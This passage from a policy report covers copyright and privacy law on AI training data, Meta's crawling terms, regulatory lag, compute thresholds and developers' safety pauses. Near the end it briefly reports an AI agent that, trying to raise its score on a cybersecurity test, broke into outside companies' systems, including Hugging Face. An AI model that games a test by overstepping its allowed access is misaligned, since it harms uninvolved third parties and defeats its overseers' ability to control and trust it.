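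Even a well-worded opt-out notice on one website doesn't protect copies of the work on others. The European Commission ordered a study of a central registry of opt-outs. Pinsent Masons reports that the study favored technology that recognizes a work even after someone has renamed or reformatted it. There are also several competing technical formats for opt-outs, and the Commission plans to publish a list of accepted ones and update it at least every two years, according to CMS.

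### Countries that have not settled the question

| Country | What the law allows | Latest steps |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Mining for non-commercial research only | The government proposed an EU-style opt-out in December 2024, then told Parliament in March 2026 that it no longer preferred that option |
| India | Fair dealing for listed purposes, with no mining exception | A government committee proposed a compulsory license in December 2025: owners could not refuse, and developers would pay royalties. The news agency ANI has been suing OpenAI in Delhi since 2024 |
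| Australia | Fair dealing for listed purposes, with no mining exception | The government ruled out a mining exception in October 2025 and asked an advisory group to consider paid licensing |
| China | No explicit mining exception | Rules from 2023 require lawful data sources and respect for intellectual property. Early rulings mostly concern what models produce, such as images of the Japanese character Ultraman |
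| Brazil | No explicit mining exception | The Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would make developers disclose the works they use and pay for them. The lower house had not voted on it by the end of 2025 |

India's proposal would have advantages for large developers. They would pay, but they would not have to negotiate with millions of owners or fear an order to stop. Creators would receive some payment without having to prove that a model had used their work, but those who object to AI training could not refuse it.

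### Does a model contain the works it learned from?

Even a broad exception for text and data mining may not cover a model that can reproduce its training data. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, has won two cases on this point in the same Munich court.

The first case concerned nine German song lyrics that ChatGPT repeated almost word for word. On November 11, 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose information about its use of the lyrics and to pay damages. It dismissed only a side claim about lyrics that ChatGPT had altered and attributed to their authors, according to PwC's *LG München* (2025). OpenAI appealed, and the higher court had not ruled by the end of July 2026.

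The second case, decided on July 31, 2026, was against Suno, the American music generator, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA typed in each song's lyrics, title and style without specifying a melody, and Suno produced recognizable versions of the tunes. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court held that the mining exception covers the copies a developer makes while preparing and analyzing data, but not a song that the finished model has memorized, because that copy serves no further analysis. Under the ruling, a model can contain a copy of a song without storing it as a separate file, as long as its parameters hold the song in a form that technical means can make perceptible.

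Suno replied that its parameters hold only general patterns and that GEMA had steered the results by repeating its prompts, between four and 176 times for each work. Repetition does help to expose rare outputs. If a model returned the original tune in only 2 percent of attempts, it would have about a 97 percent chance of returning it at least once in 176 attempts. But a long melody is very unlikely to match by chance, so even one close match is good evidence that the model holds the tune. How rarely the tune appears matters more for judging how much harm the outputs do.

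Research on text models partly supports the court. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time, but had memorized very little of most other books they tested. On the Munich court's view, a model may therefore infringe the copyright in a few famous works but not in thousands of obscure works it was trained on.

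The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, whose Stable Diffusion model was trained on millions of images, many of them Getty's. Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures, but Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Stability's witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training took place on servers outside the UK. Stability's poor records made this hard to disprove. Getty dropped its claim about training, and also dropped a claim about the model's outputs after Stability agreed to block the prompts in question.

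The remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into Britain. On November 4, 2025, the judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an infringing copy. But she found that Stable Diffusion isn't one because it doesn't store any of the pictures, as Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) explains. Getty won only a limited finding of trademark infringement.

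Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. Getty argues that an infringing copy need not contain a copy of the work. The judge who gave permission to appeal wrote that the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications", according to Tobitt (2025). If Getty wins, a developer could infringe British copyright by importing a model that it trained in a way that would be unlawful in Britain, even if the model had memorized nothing.

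Differences in evidence explain part of the disagreement between the London and Munich courts. GEMA showed the court recognizable outputs, while Getty had dropped its output claim. The Munich ruling also requires more of developers in practice. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court held developers responsible for preventing further infringement even though it knew they can't easily remove a work from a finished model. Filters can catch outputs, but in the court's view the copy inside the model would remain unlawful until the developer got a license or retrained.

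### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

Like Company v. Google is the first generative AI case before the EU's highest court. One of the Hungarian news websites run by Like Company published an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and Google's chatbot Gemini gave a user a detailed summary of it. The publisher says such answers replace visits to its sites, and that Google also used its articles for training. Google denies that Gemini stores or retrieves copies of articles, and attributes similarities to coincidence or hallucination.

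On November 3, 2026, Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the court's judges, published his opinion. The judges usually follow these opinions but don't have to. Szpunar thought the court should not answer the questions on training because nothing showed that Gemini had trained on the publisher's articles. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), he added that Article 4 would in principle permit training as long as the developer had lawful access and the owner had not opted out.

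Most of the opinion is about chatbots that fetch a live page to answer a question. Szpunar considers how the chatbot got the article, since bypassing a paywall or an effective block on scraping would count against Google. He also considers whether the answer still recognizably uses the article's expression, to the point where the user doesn't need to read the original. A paraphrase can still infringe, but anyone may report the facts. A provider would be responsible if infringement was built into its business or if it had no credible safeguards, but not for an occasional accident.

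Szpunar thought Google had probably not infringed Like Company's rights, though that is for the Hungarian court to decide. His test would leave many publishers without a remedy, because a chatbot can take their readers by reporting the facts in its own words.

The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) welcomes parts of the opinion and reads it as support for opt-outs in ordinary language. It also objects that a lack of evidence of training does not prove that none took place, since only the developer has the records. The court will rule in the coming months and could decide the case without addressing memorization, which would leave the Munich judgments to the German appeal courts.

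### What developers must publish

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever the model's size, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a summary of its training content. The summary is meant to give copyright owners some of the information they lack.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how a developer can meet the copyright duty. Signatories promise to obey robots.txt and other accepted opt-out formats, stay off sites that courts have recognized as piracy sites, and handle complaints from copyright owners. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. All of them must still comply with the Act.

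The Commission published an official template for the summary in July 2025. It asks for:

- the size of the training data within broad ranges, the highest for text being "more than 10 trillion tokens";
- the names of large public datasets;
- whether the developer has licensed data from owners, but not which owners;
- the names of its crawlers, when they collected data, and the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content;
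- whether it used customers' data or text written by other models;
- how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

Small companies can list fewer domains. The list is most useful to owners of large websites, who may learn from it that a crawler took their content. It doesn't identify which articles were taken, or whether they remained in the data after cleaning. A small local newspaper may not appear at all, and an author whose book came from a scanned copy would learn almost nothing.

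Suno argued in Munich that publishing the summary would satisfy its copyright obligations. The court rejected this, saying that the summary is meant to help owners enforce their rights and that describing unlicensed copying does not make it lawful.

Under California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, a developer whose generative AI is available to Californians must post a high-level summary of its datasets. The summary must list their sources or owners and state whether they include copyrighted works or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Unlike the EU template, the law doesn't require a list of domains, and it sets no penalty of its own.

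xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. The company argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, so forced disclosure would take its property without compensation and also compel it to speak in violation of the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The trade-secret argument has some basis, because a competitor could learn a good deal from a list of well-chosen sources. But a "high-level summary" reveals little of that, and the vaguer the disclosures a developer can get away with, the weaker its complaint.

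### What an owner can learn in practice

Developers often describe their training data very briefly. OpenAI and Anthropic do so in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The 2025 cards for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 are not the summaries EU law requires, but they show how much the two companies were willing to disclose before the Commission could impose fines.

| An owner's question | Claude Opus 4 card | GPT-5 card | EU template |
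|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer copy my website? | Public web pages up to March 2025; no sites named | Public internet data; no sites named | Yes, for the largest tenth of domains |
| Did it respect my opt-out? | Anthropic says its crawler follows robots.txt and avoids pages behind a login | No statement | The developer must describe its measures |
| Did it use my book? | No titles | No titles | Only if a named public dataset contains the book |
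| Who sold it data? | "Third parties" | Partners, unnamed | Whether it has licenses, without names |

An author could not have discovered Anthropic's library of pirated books from descriptions like these. The public learned about it through the authors' lawsuit. The Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, publishes the Olmo 3 training data itself, so copyright owners can search it for their own pages. No leading commercial developer does this.

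The EU summaries should improve on the system cards, but developers don't have to publish them for older models until August 2027. A publisher with a complaint about the 2023 version of Gemini would still have to rely on a court for evidence.

### Can a developer train somewhere more lenient?

Copyright law is territorial, so a court normally applies the law of the country where the copying happened. A developer can therefore change which country's law governs its training by moving its servers. To test the limits of this, suppose a developer trains a model on German songs in Japan and sells it to customers in Germany.

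| What the developer does | Law that applies | Does training in Japan help? |
|---|---|---|
| Collects songs and trains on them in Japan | Japan's copyright law | Yes; German opt-outs do not apply |
| Keeps the finished model on a German server | Germany's copyright law | No, if the model memorized the songs and the Munich rulings stand |
| Produces music for German users | Germany's copyright law | No, if the music recognizably reuses the songs |
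| Sells the model in the EU | The AI Act | No, according to the EU |

The developer would have to do all its copying in Japan, including crawling and cleaning, because a copy stored in Germany at any stage would fall under German law. It could also keep the finished model off German servers, but that might not be enough, since the Munich court held that simply offering Suno's service to the public in Germany infringed copyright.

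Getty's British case against Stability shows that a developer can avoid liability under a country's copyright law by training abroad, when the model doesn't reproduce anything. Stability had engineers in Britain, but the claim over training failed because the computers were elsewhere. Getty is suing separately in the United States, where most of the training took place.

A developer that copies works in one country can sometimes be sued over those copies in another, under the first country's law. The Munich court ruled on copies that Suno had made in the United States, and applied American law. It held that fair use did not protect Suno because Suno's outputs closely resembled the originals, whereas the developers in the Anthropic and Meta cases had not given users substantial parts of the authors' books. dpa-AFX's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung* reports that the court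 also relied on Suno's evasion of download protections and its commercial purpose. The court took jurisdiction under a special German rule that lets collecting societies add claims about infringements elsewhere to a local case. A newspaper or novelist suing alone could not use that rule. The judgment is not final, and American courts don't have to follow a German court's reading of American law.

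If Suno had trained in Japan, the same court would presumably have applied Japanese law to the training, and Suno might have done better on that part. But a large training run is harder to move than a music generator's training, because a frontier developer has to train where it has chips and power. Singapore also has a generous copyright exception, but under the November 2026 export rule, shipping advanced chips there requires a license unless the buyer is an American company.

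### The EU's claim over training abroad

The AI Act's preamble states that any provider selling a general-purpose model in the EU should comply with the copyright-policy duty, wherever the training took place. The stated reason is fairness to competitors. Without such a requirement, a developer that trains in France and has to respect opt-outs would lose out to one that ignored them in Texas and then sold its model in Paris.

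There are two good legal objections. The first is that a preamble can help judges interpret a law but can't create a duty that the articles don't contain. The second is that the relevant article requires only a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright", and EU copyright law does not govern copies made in Texas. An American developer could say that its policy is to respect opt-outs whenever EU law applies, and that EU law does not apply to its training in Texas. Critics also object on principle that the EU would be extending its choice to countries that have chosen differently, including Japan, where copyright owners have no right to opt out.

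Supporters answer that the duty is a condition of selling a product, just as the EU can require a foreign carmaker to fit certain brakes without claiming to regulate its factory. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a buyer can inspect brakes but may not be able to tell from a model whether its developer respected opt-outs.

The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the duty, but a copyright owner can't sue for infringement on the basis of that breach. The Munich court held in the Suno case that the AI Act neither adds a copyright exception nor extends the existing one. If a developer copied a work in Texas, the owner would still need to win under American law, or show that the model or its answers reproduce the work in Europe.

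## When may developers train on what their users post and type?

Users license what they write to a developer when they accept its terms of service, so the developer rarely needs a copyright exception to train on it. Privacy, consumer and competition law set the limits. Meta, Google and SpaceXAI, which owns the social network X, can train on the posts, pictures and videos that people publish on their platforms. Any developer with a chatbot or coding tool can also train on what people type into it and the files they share.

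Users' posts and prompts are both very large sources of data. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that Facebook and Instagram held hundreds of billions of public images, and estimated that this was more data than Common Crawl had. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day. At a guess of 100 tokens per prompt, its users type 15 trillion tokens every two months, as much as a modern text dataset contains. Most of this text is too repetitive for pretraining. Conversations are more useful in the later stages of training, because they show what people ask for, where an answer failed, and whether a programmer kept the code the model suggested.

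### What the terms allow

The table gives the terms as they stood in early 2026.

| Service | Personal accounts, by default | How to refuse | How long the company keeps chats | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Trains on adults' public posts and on chats with Meta AI | Objection form in Europe and some other countries; no general opt-out in the United States | No fixed limit; users can delete chats | Public posts get no general exemption |
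| X and Grok | Trains on public posts and Grok chats | A switch in the privacy settings | Up to 30 days after deletion | Excluded for Grok's business and programming services |
| Google Gemini | Trains on a sample of adults' chats and uploads | Turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months; up to three years if a person has reviewed the chat | Excluded for Workspace and the paid programming service |
| ChatGPT | Trains on chats | A switch in the data settings | Up to 30 days after deletion | Excluded |
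| Claude | Asks the user, with the switch already set to "on" | A switch in the privacy settings | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Excluded |

Anthropic was late to adopt this approach. Until the fall of 2025, it did not normally train on consumers' chats. It then gave existing users until October 8 to choose whether to allow it. The change also covered coding sessions on personal accounts. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, made a similar change for individual subscribers to its Copilot coding tool in April 2026.

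Business customers get better terms because they can switch providers, and a bank would not put client files into a tool that trained on them. But the exemption from training depends on the account, so if an employee pastes a confidential contract into a personal ChatGPT account, consumer terms apply.

If a ChatGPT user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has turned training off. A court can also require a company to keep chat logs it would otherwise delete. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to do this, and the order applied to new chats until late September.

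### Consent or legitimate interests?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information about an identifiable person, including what that person posts in public. A company needs a legal basis to use it. Consent has to be free, informed and specific, and the EU's highest court held in 2019 that a pre-ticked box doesn't count. The default settings in the table would therefore fail as consent, so developers in Europe rely mainly on "legitimate interests". This basis lets a company proceed without asking if it passes a three-step test:

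1. The company must have a lawful and real interest, such as building a chatbot that understands European languages.
2. It must need the personal data for that purpose, with no less intrusive way to achieve it.
3. People's rights must not outweigh its interest. Regulators look at whether people would expect the use, how sensitive the data is, and whether the company has reduced the harm, for example by removing names.

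People can object to the use of their data under legitimate interests, but each Meta user has to find the objection form to do so. If Meta relied on consent instead, it would have to persuade each user to agree.

The privacy group noyb, which has fought Meta for years, says training on users' data should require their consent. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that legitimate interests did not justify Meta's personalized advertising, and noyb argues that training is worse because nobody can undo it. Meta says a model learns general patterns, whereas advertising builds a profile of each person. That difference is real, but it doesn't address noyb's objection that training can't be undone.

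An Italian fine shows how strict consent requirements can be. Sky TG24's *Garante* (2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority fined Meta €805 million in November, about €40 for each of the roughly 20 million Italians who use Facebook on Android phones. Facebook had asked only once for access to the phone's photo gallery, to cover several functions, and its feature that suggested photos to post was on by default. The authority found no valid consent. The case was not about AI training, and Meta denies training AI on the photos. The fine relied on a separate Italian rule that requires consent for reading information on a phone.

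### What European authorities have decided

Meta planned to start training on Europeans' public posts in June 2024 but paused when the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main EU privacy regulator, asked it to. Brazil's regulator stopped the same plan there in July. The regulator found "excessive and unjustified obstacles" to opting out, according to Euronews' *Meta banned from using data in Brazil for AI training* (2024). Ronaldo Lemos, of a technology think tank in Rio de Janeiro, objected that Brazil was punishing the only large company that had announced its plans. The regulator lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and make objecting easier.

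The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for guidance. The board's December 2024 opinion accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, case by case. It also said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. Regulators can fine a developer that trained unlawfully, order it to delete part of the dataset or, in serious cases, order it to erase the model.

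Meta then announced that it would start training on May 27, 2025. A German consumer organization asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction, and the court refused on May 23. It thought that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no equally effective alternative existed, and that Meta had reduced the harm by using only public posts, removing direct identifiers such as names from the dataset, and giving users time to object. Sensitive facts about other people were a harder issue, since someone may post about a friend's illness. The court thought the ban on using such facts applied only once the friend asked for them to be removed.

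This ruling was preliminary, so it doesn't bind a court that hears the full case, though it could not be appealed further. A second German court refused a similar request that August because it saw no urgency once training had begun. Meta has trained on European posts since the planned date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that AI training can be a legitimate interest and to give people an unconditional right to object.

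Without waiting for permission, X turned on a setting in 2024 that let it train Grok on users' posts, and the Irish regulator took it to court. X promised to stop using posts it had collected from Europeans between May 7 and August 1 of that year. The regulator opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025 and had not announced a decision by early 2026.

Italy's data protection authority took the strongest action against a chatbot developer. It blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had not identified a legal basis before training on personal data. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

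### Deleting data from a finished model

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in many situations. A company can easily delete a post from a server or a dataset, but a model trained on that post has no separate record of it to delete. The post may have slightly changed billions of parameters that millions of other examples also changed.

A developer can remove a post's influence on a model by retraining without it, but this is expensive. Pretraining Llama 3 405B again would take about 30 million H100-hours at 35 percent utilization, or $60 million at $2 an hour. No developer will spend that to remove one post, though it can leave the post out of its next model at almost no cost.

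Researchers have tried "unlearning", further training that pushes a model to forget particular examples, with unreliable results. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that models seemed to keep only 21 percent of the material they were meant to forget, but the figure rose to 83 percent when the researchers stored the parameters with fewer bits, a routine way to save memory. Output filters can protect the person, but the information stays in the model, as it does with memorized songs.

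### American deletion orders

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses its power against unfair and deceptive business practices. It has several times made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app that had trained face recognition on its users' pictures and misled them about the setting that controlled the feature. Everalbum had to delete the pictures and the models. Later settlements required the diet company WW to delete algorithms built on children's data, and Amazon's doorbell company Ring to delete models derived from videos its staff had reviewed unlawfully.

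These cases mostly punish broken promises, and a company that says in its terms that it trains on chats breaks no promise by doing so. The FTC warned in February 2024 that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow training on data people had already provided could be unfair or deceptive. All three orders came from settlements with companies whose models were small. Deleting a frontier model would cost its developer far more than retraining it, because the developer would lose the income the model brings in. Anthropic, for example, earned about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. A developer facing that loss would fight the order in court.

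About twenty states have broad privacy laws. These laws generally let residents have their data deleted and opt out of its sale or use for targeted advertising, but they give no general right to stop the company that collected the data from training on it. Most also exempt information that people have made public, including most social media posts. California amended its law in 2024 to state that personal information can exist inside an AI system, so a deletion request might apply to a model that can reproduce that information. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models.

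### Meta's terms for business websites

In October 2026 Meta tried to use its terms to reach content outside its platforms. The new Commercial Terms, due to take effect on October 30, covered anyone who used Facebook or Instagram for business, including a newspaper with a free page. Engadget's *Meta tweaks its new terms of service after backlash against scraping* quotes a clause that let Meta crawl websites associated with the business and use "any content" there to develop, improve and train its products. Meta could also create "test credentials" for access, which worried publishers with paywalls. According to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers*, continued business use counted as agreement.

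Such a clause would let Meta avoid the fair-use dispute. The Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026) explains that a company with a contractual right to train doesn't have to show that its copying is fair. But the clause might be unenforceable if customers didn't really agree to it. A US appeals court held in 2007 that a telephone company could not bind a customer to new terms it had merely posted on its website.

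Within days Meta removed the word "train" and limited the purpose to "advertising and business products". It said the clause was never about scraping news sites. But the media lawyer Matt Topic says in Search Engine Journal's *Meta Drops Training From Its Crawl Clause And Keeps The Crawl* that "develop" is broad enough to include training. Meta also promised to keep honoring robots.txt, but Rijo (2026) points out in *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints* that the new text didn't mention robots.txt.

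Two courts then intervened, each without hearing Meta first:

- **Norway:** On October 28 the Oslo District Court barred Meta from introducing the terms until a final ruling on their legality. Swissinfo's *Tribunal da Noruega bloqueia temporariamente novos termos de uso da Meta* reports that ten media groups had sued. The legal question is whether Meta abused a dominant position, according to Dagens PS's *Norsk domstol stoppar Meta*, since publishers could refuse only by deleting their accounts.
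- **Brazil:** On November 3 a São Paulo judge suspended the clause for members of three media associations. The Straits Times' *Court orders Meta to halt training on Brazilian media content* reports that he thought the harm would be irreversible once a model had trained on their work. The order also forbids Meta to collect or train on the members' content without permission, or to penalize those who reject the terms.

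The media groups' accounts of the orders are accurate, but both orders are provisional. Meta shelved the terms worldwide on November 5, and Prensa SC reported in *Meta pausó sus términos para rastrear sitios de empresas* that neither order had been lifted. The Norwegian order has little practical effect while the terms are on hold, but the Brazilian one still matters because it restricts training itself. Its fine is one million reais a day (about €162,000), capped at 100 million according to Gama (2026) in *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização*. That maximum, about €16 million, is less than half of what OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp in a year.

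Britain's competition authority, the CMA, opened its own investigation on October 30. It is examining whether Meta holds a dominant position and has imposed unfair terms, and it can order temporary measures before it decides (CMA, 2026).

Meta still plans to change its commercial terms, and its *Our Approach to Updating Our Commercial Terms of Service* (2026) promises a revised text and more consultation in early 2027. The older terms remain in force, and since August 2025 those for advertisers have let Meta crawl an advertiser's website for purposes that include "research and training". A newspaper that advertises subscriptions on Facebook may therefore have already granted Meta much of what publishers were protesting about.

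### Does an opt-out give people control?

No frontier developer seems to have published how many users turn training off. The best comparison is online advertising, where companies have tried both opt-out and opt-in systems. Johnson, Shriver and Du found in 2020 that only 0.23 percent of American ad impressions came from people who had used the industry's opt-out from behavioral advertising. Since 2021 Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before tracking users across other companies' apps, and the analytics firm Flurry found that only about a quarter of users agreed. The two systems differ in more than the default, since the advertising opt-out was hard to find and Apple's question fills the screen. Even so, differences in what people want can't easily explain so large a gap. Lawenda's survey of website owners also suggests that defaults matter, because owners refused AI training far more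 often when their software did it for them.

A survey that noyb commissioned in Germany in 2025 found that only 7 percent of Meta's users wanted it to train on their data. That figure may be too low, because noyb campaigns against Meta and people often tell pollsters they care more about privacy than their behavior suggests. Even if a quarter of users agreed when asked, a consent rule would exclude three-quarters of Meta's European posts from training, while an opt-out used by one person in a hundred would exclude 1 percent.

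Anthropic's screen falls between these designs. Every existing user had to see the question, which is better than hiding a switch in a menu, but anyone who clicked the large "Accept" button without looking agreed to training.

An opt-out works better for people who do use it, but it has limits. It usually applies only to future training, so it does not remove a person's data from a model that has already been trained. It also covers only what that person posts or types. Meta says it may still use information about people who have objected, or who have never had an account, if someone else shares it in a public post or caption.

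## How far does acquisition run ahead of the rules?

Developers have usually finished using something by the time a court or agency decides whether they may take it. Similarly, people sometimes opt out only after their data has been used for training.

| What happened | Rule or ruling that dealt with it | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters sued ROSS over its training data (May 2020) | Third Circuit's fair-use ruling (September 2026) | 6 years 4 months |
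| Anthropic downloaded books from Library Genesis (June 2021) | Final approval of the settlement (July 2026) | 5 years 1 month |
| The US restricted chip sales to China but not rentals (October 2022) | Remote-access rule (November 2026) | 4 years 1 month |
| OpenAI finished training GPT-4, probably the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP (August 2022) | EU duty to notify (August 2025); fines possible from August 2026 | 3 years, or 4 to the first possible fine |
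| xAI began installing turbines at Southaven (August 2025) | Ruling that they are not "mobile sources" (October 2026) | 1 year 2 months, with the case still open |
| Meta's new crawling terms were due to take effect (October 30, 2026) | Oslo court's order against them (October 28, 2026) | Two days early |

According to Judge Alsup's 2025 ruling, Anthropic downloaded a smaller collection called Books3 early in 2021, the Library Genesis copies that June, and more from another shadow library in July 2022. The authors sued in August 2024, 38 months after the Library Genesis download, and the case took another 23 months. Secrecy therefore caused more of the delay than the court did. The settlement also left the law no clearer because, as Sher Tremonte points out, it set no rule on training with unlawfully obtained works.

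BIS had said since 2009 that its rules did not cover computing services, so it knew about the gap for rented chips when it wrote the 2022 controls. Secrecy therefore can't explain the delay in closing it. At the growth rates Epoch AI has measured, the world's stock of AI compute grew roughly a hundredfold before BIS closed the gap.

The two shortest delays involved things outsiders could see. Neighbors could photograph the turbines, and Meta had to publish its terms before they could bind anyone.

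### Commitments in the same period

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is an average increase of more than $1 billion a day. Contracts with Google and Amazon, which run from April and May, probably account for most of it. Between July and late October, the company signed about $245 billion in further commitments, a figure that includes leases.

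During those first six months, California's SB 53 took effect, New York amended an act that was not yet in force, FERC asked grid operators to justify their rules, and BIS loosened its policy on selling chips to China. None of these actions required Anthropic to tell an agency what it was buying. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report of September 29, which was based on a confidential draft of the prospectus. That report put planned spending at $518 billion or more over a decade, with about 80 percent owed regardless of use. The public saw the contracts four weeks later.

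The comparison overstates the gap a little, because a commitment is a promise to pay for capacity that may not exist for years. A few large contracts can multiply total commitments without changing how many chips a company is running. Anthropic's spending on compute, a better measure of the capacity it has, has been growing about fourfold a year.

### How long a compute threshold lasts

The frontier AI laws apply above a fixed amount of training FLOP, and the largest training runs keep growing. Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at ten times the largest run to date, and the largest run grows by a factor of g each year. After t years it has grown by gᵗ, so it reaches the threshold when gᵗ = 10, which gives:

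t = log 10 / log g

| Growth in the largest run | Threshold set at 10 times the largest run | Threshold set at 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Fourfold a year | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Fivefold a year | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Developers of closed models now publish so little that newer evidence is indirect, but OpenAI's compute capacity and Anthropic's compute spending have both grown about fourfold a year. Fourfold a year is therefore the best current estimate for the largest runs, and at that rate their compute grows tenfold in about 1.7 years. Runs could grow more slowly than capacity if developers used a larger share of their chips to serve customers.

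The formula was fairly accurate for the one threshold old enough to check. President Biden set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, five times the compute used to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At fourfold annual growth, the largest run should have passed the threshold after 1.2 years, around the end of 2024. xAI finished pretraining Grok 3 in about January 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that the model took several times 10²⁶ FLOP.

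A compute threshold is still useful after a developer passes it, because that is when the developer's duties begin, but two problems follow. First, smaller companies also reach it. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a company whose runs are a sixteenth the size of the largest passes the threshold two years after the leader, and a rule meant for a handful of developers then covers many. Second, better algorithms make models below the threshold more capable. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI estimated, 1.7 years after the legislature sets a threshold, a model just under it can do what took about 5.6 times as much compute when the threshold was set.

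On this arithmetic, the FRONTIER Act's review every two years would come a little late. Legislators could instead tie the threshold to the largest known training run. That would keep the rule narrow, but it could exempt a model that can still help with a cyberattack, just because a competitor has trained a bigger one.

### The contracts are visible early

There is a good case that regulators have enough time but don't use it. Anthropic contracts for most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and a large data center leaves records in grid applications, zoning hearings, air permits and bond sales. An official who read them all could estimate a developer's capacity a year or more ahead.

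Agencies can write rules well within that time. BIS's remote-access rule took effect three days after its release, and SB 53 took effect about three months after Governor Newsom signed it. Most of the years in the table went to deciding whether to act or to litigation.

The trail has gaps, though. Most developers have not published their contracts, and even Anthropic's show dollars and not H100e.

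Collecting data leaves much less evidence than building a data center. A developer needs no building permit to crawl the web, and over a connection of one gigabit per second, the 81.7 terabytes that Meta's employees took from shadow libraries would download in under eight days. A regulator can learn of a data center before it is built but may not learn of a dataset until years after it is collected, so early notice is a more realistic goal for compute than for data.

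### Do voluntary safeguards respond to acquisition?

Developers' safety frameworks mostly tie safeguards to a model's measured capabilities. In the versions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by the end of 2025, stricter safeguards applied once tests suggested that a model could, for example, substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, but buying even a million chips triggered no requirements.

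Some developers' frameworks did use growth in compute to trigger testing. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. Google DeepMind's, in 2024, used a sixfold increase. Developers' compute is growing fourfold a year, and the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, so a developer would reach Anthropic's trigger in about seven months. That schedule assumes the tests can keep up, but CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

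OpenAI's best-known pause followed an accident in July 2026, when an AI agent trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into outside companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also slowed down temporarily that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such decisions were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

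Anthropic's announcement of November 30 went further because no incident had prompted it. Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided to require better alignment and security first (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Unlike a capability test, this condition applied before the model existed. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

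Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added Anthropic's six-week delay to the group's model of AI progress. The median result was that dangerous capabilities would arrive 2 to 3 days later, about 6 percent of the delay. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The estimate is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and kept doing research. Its staff and chips can work on experiments, improvements to existing models, and methods for the next run.

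Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's commitments. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it for research that makes future models more capable.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
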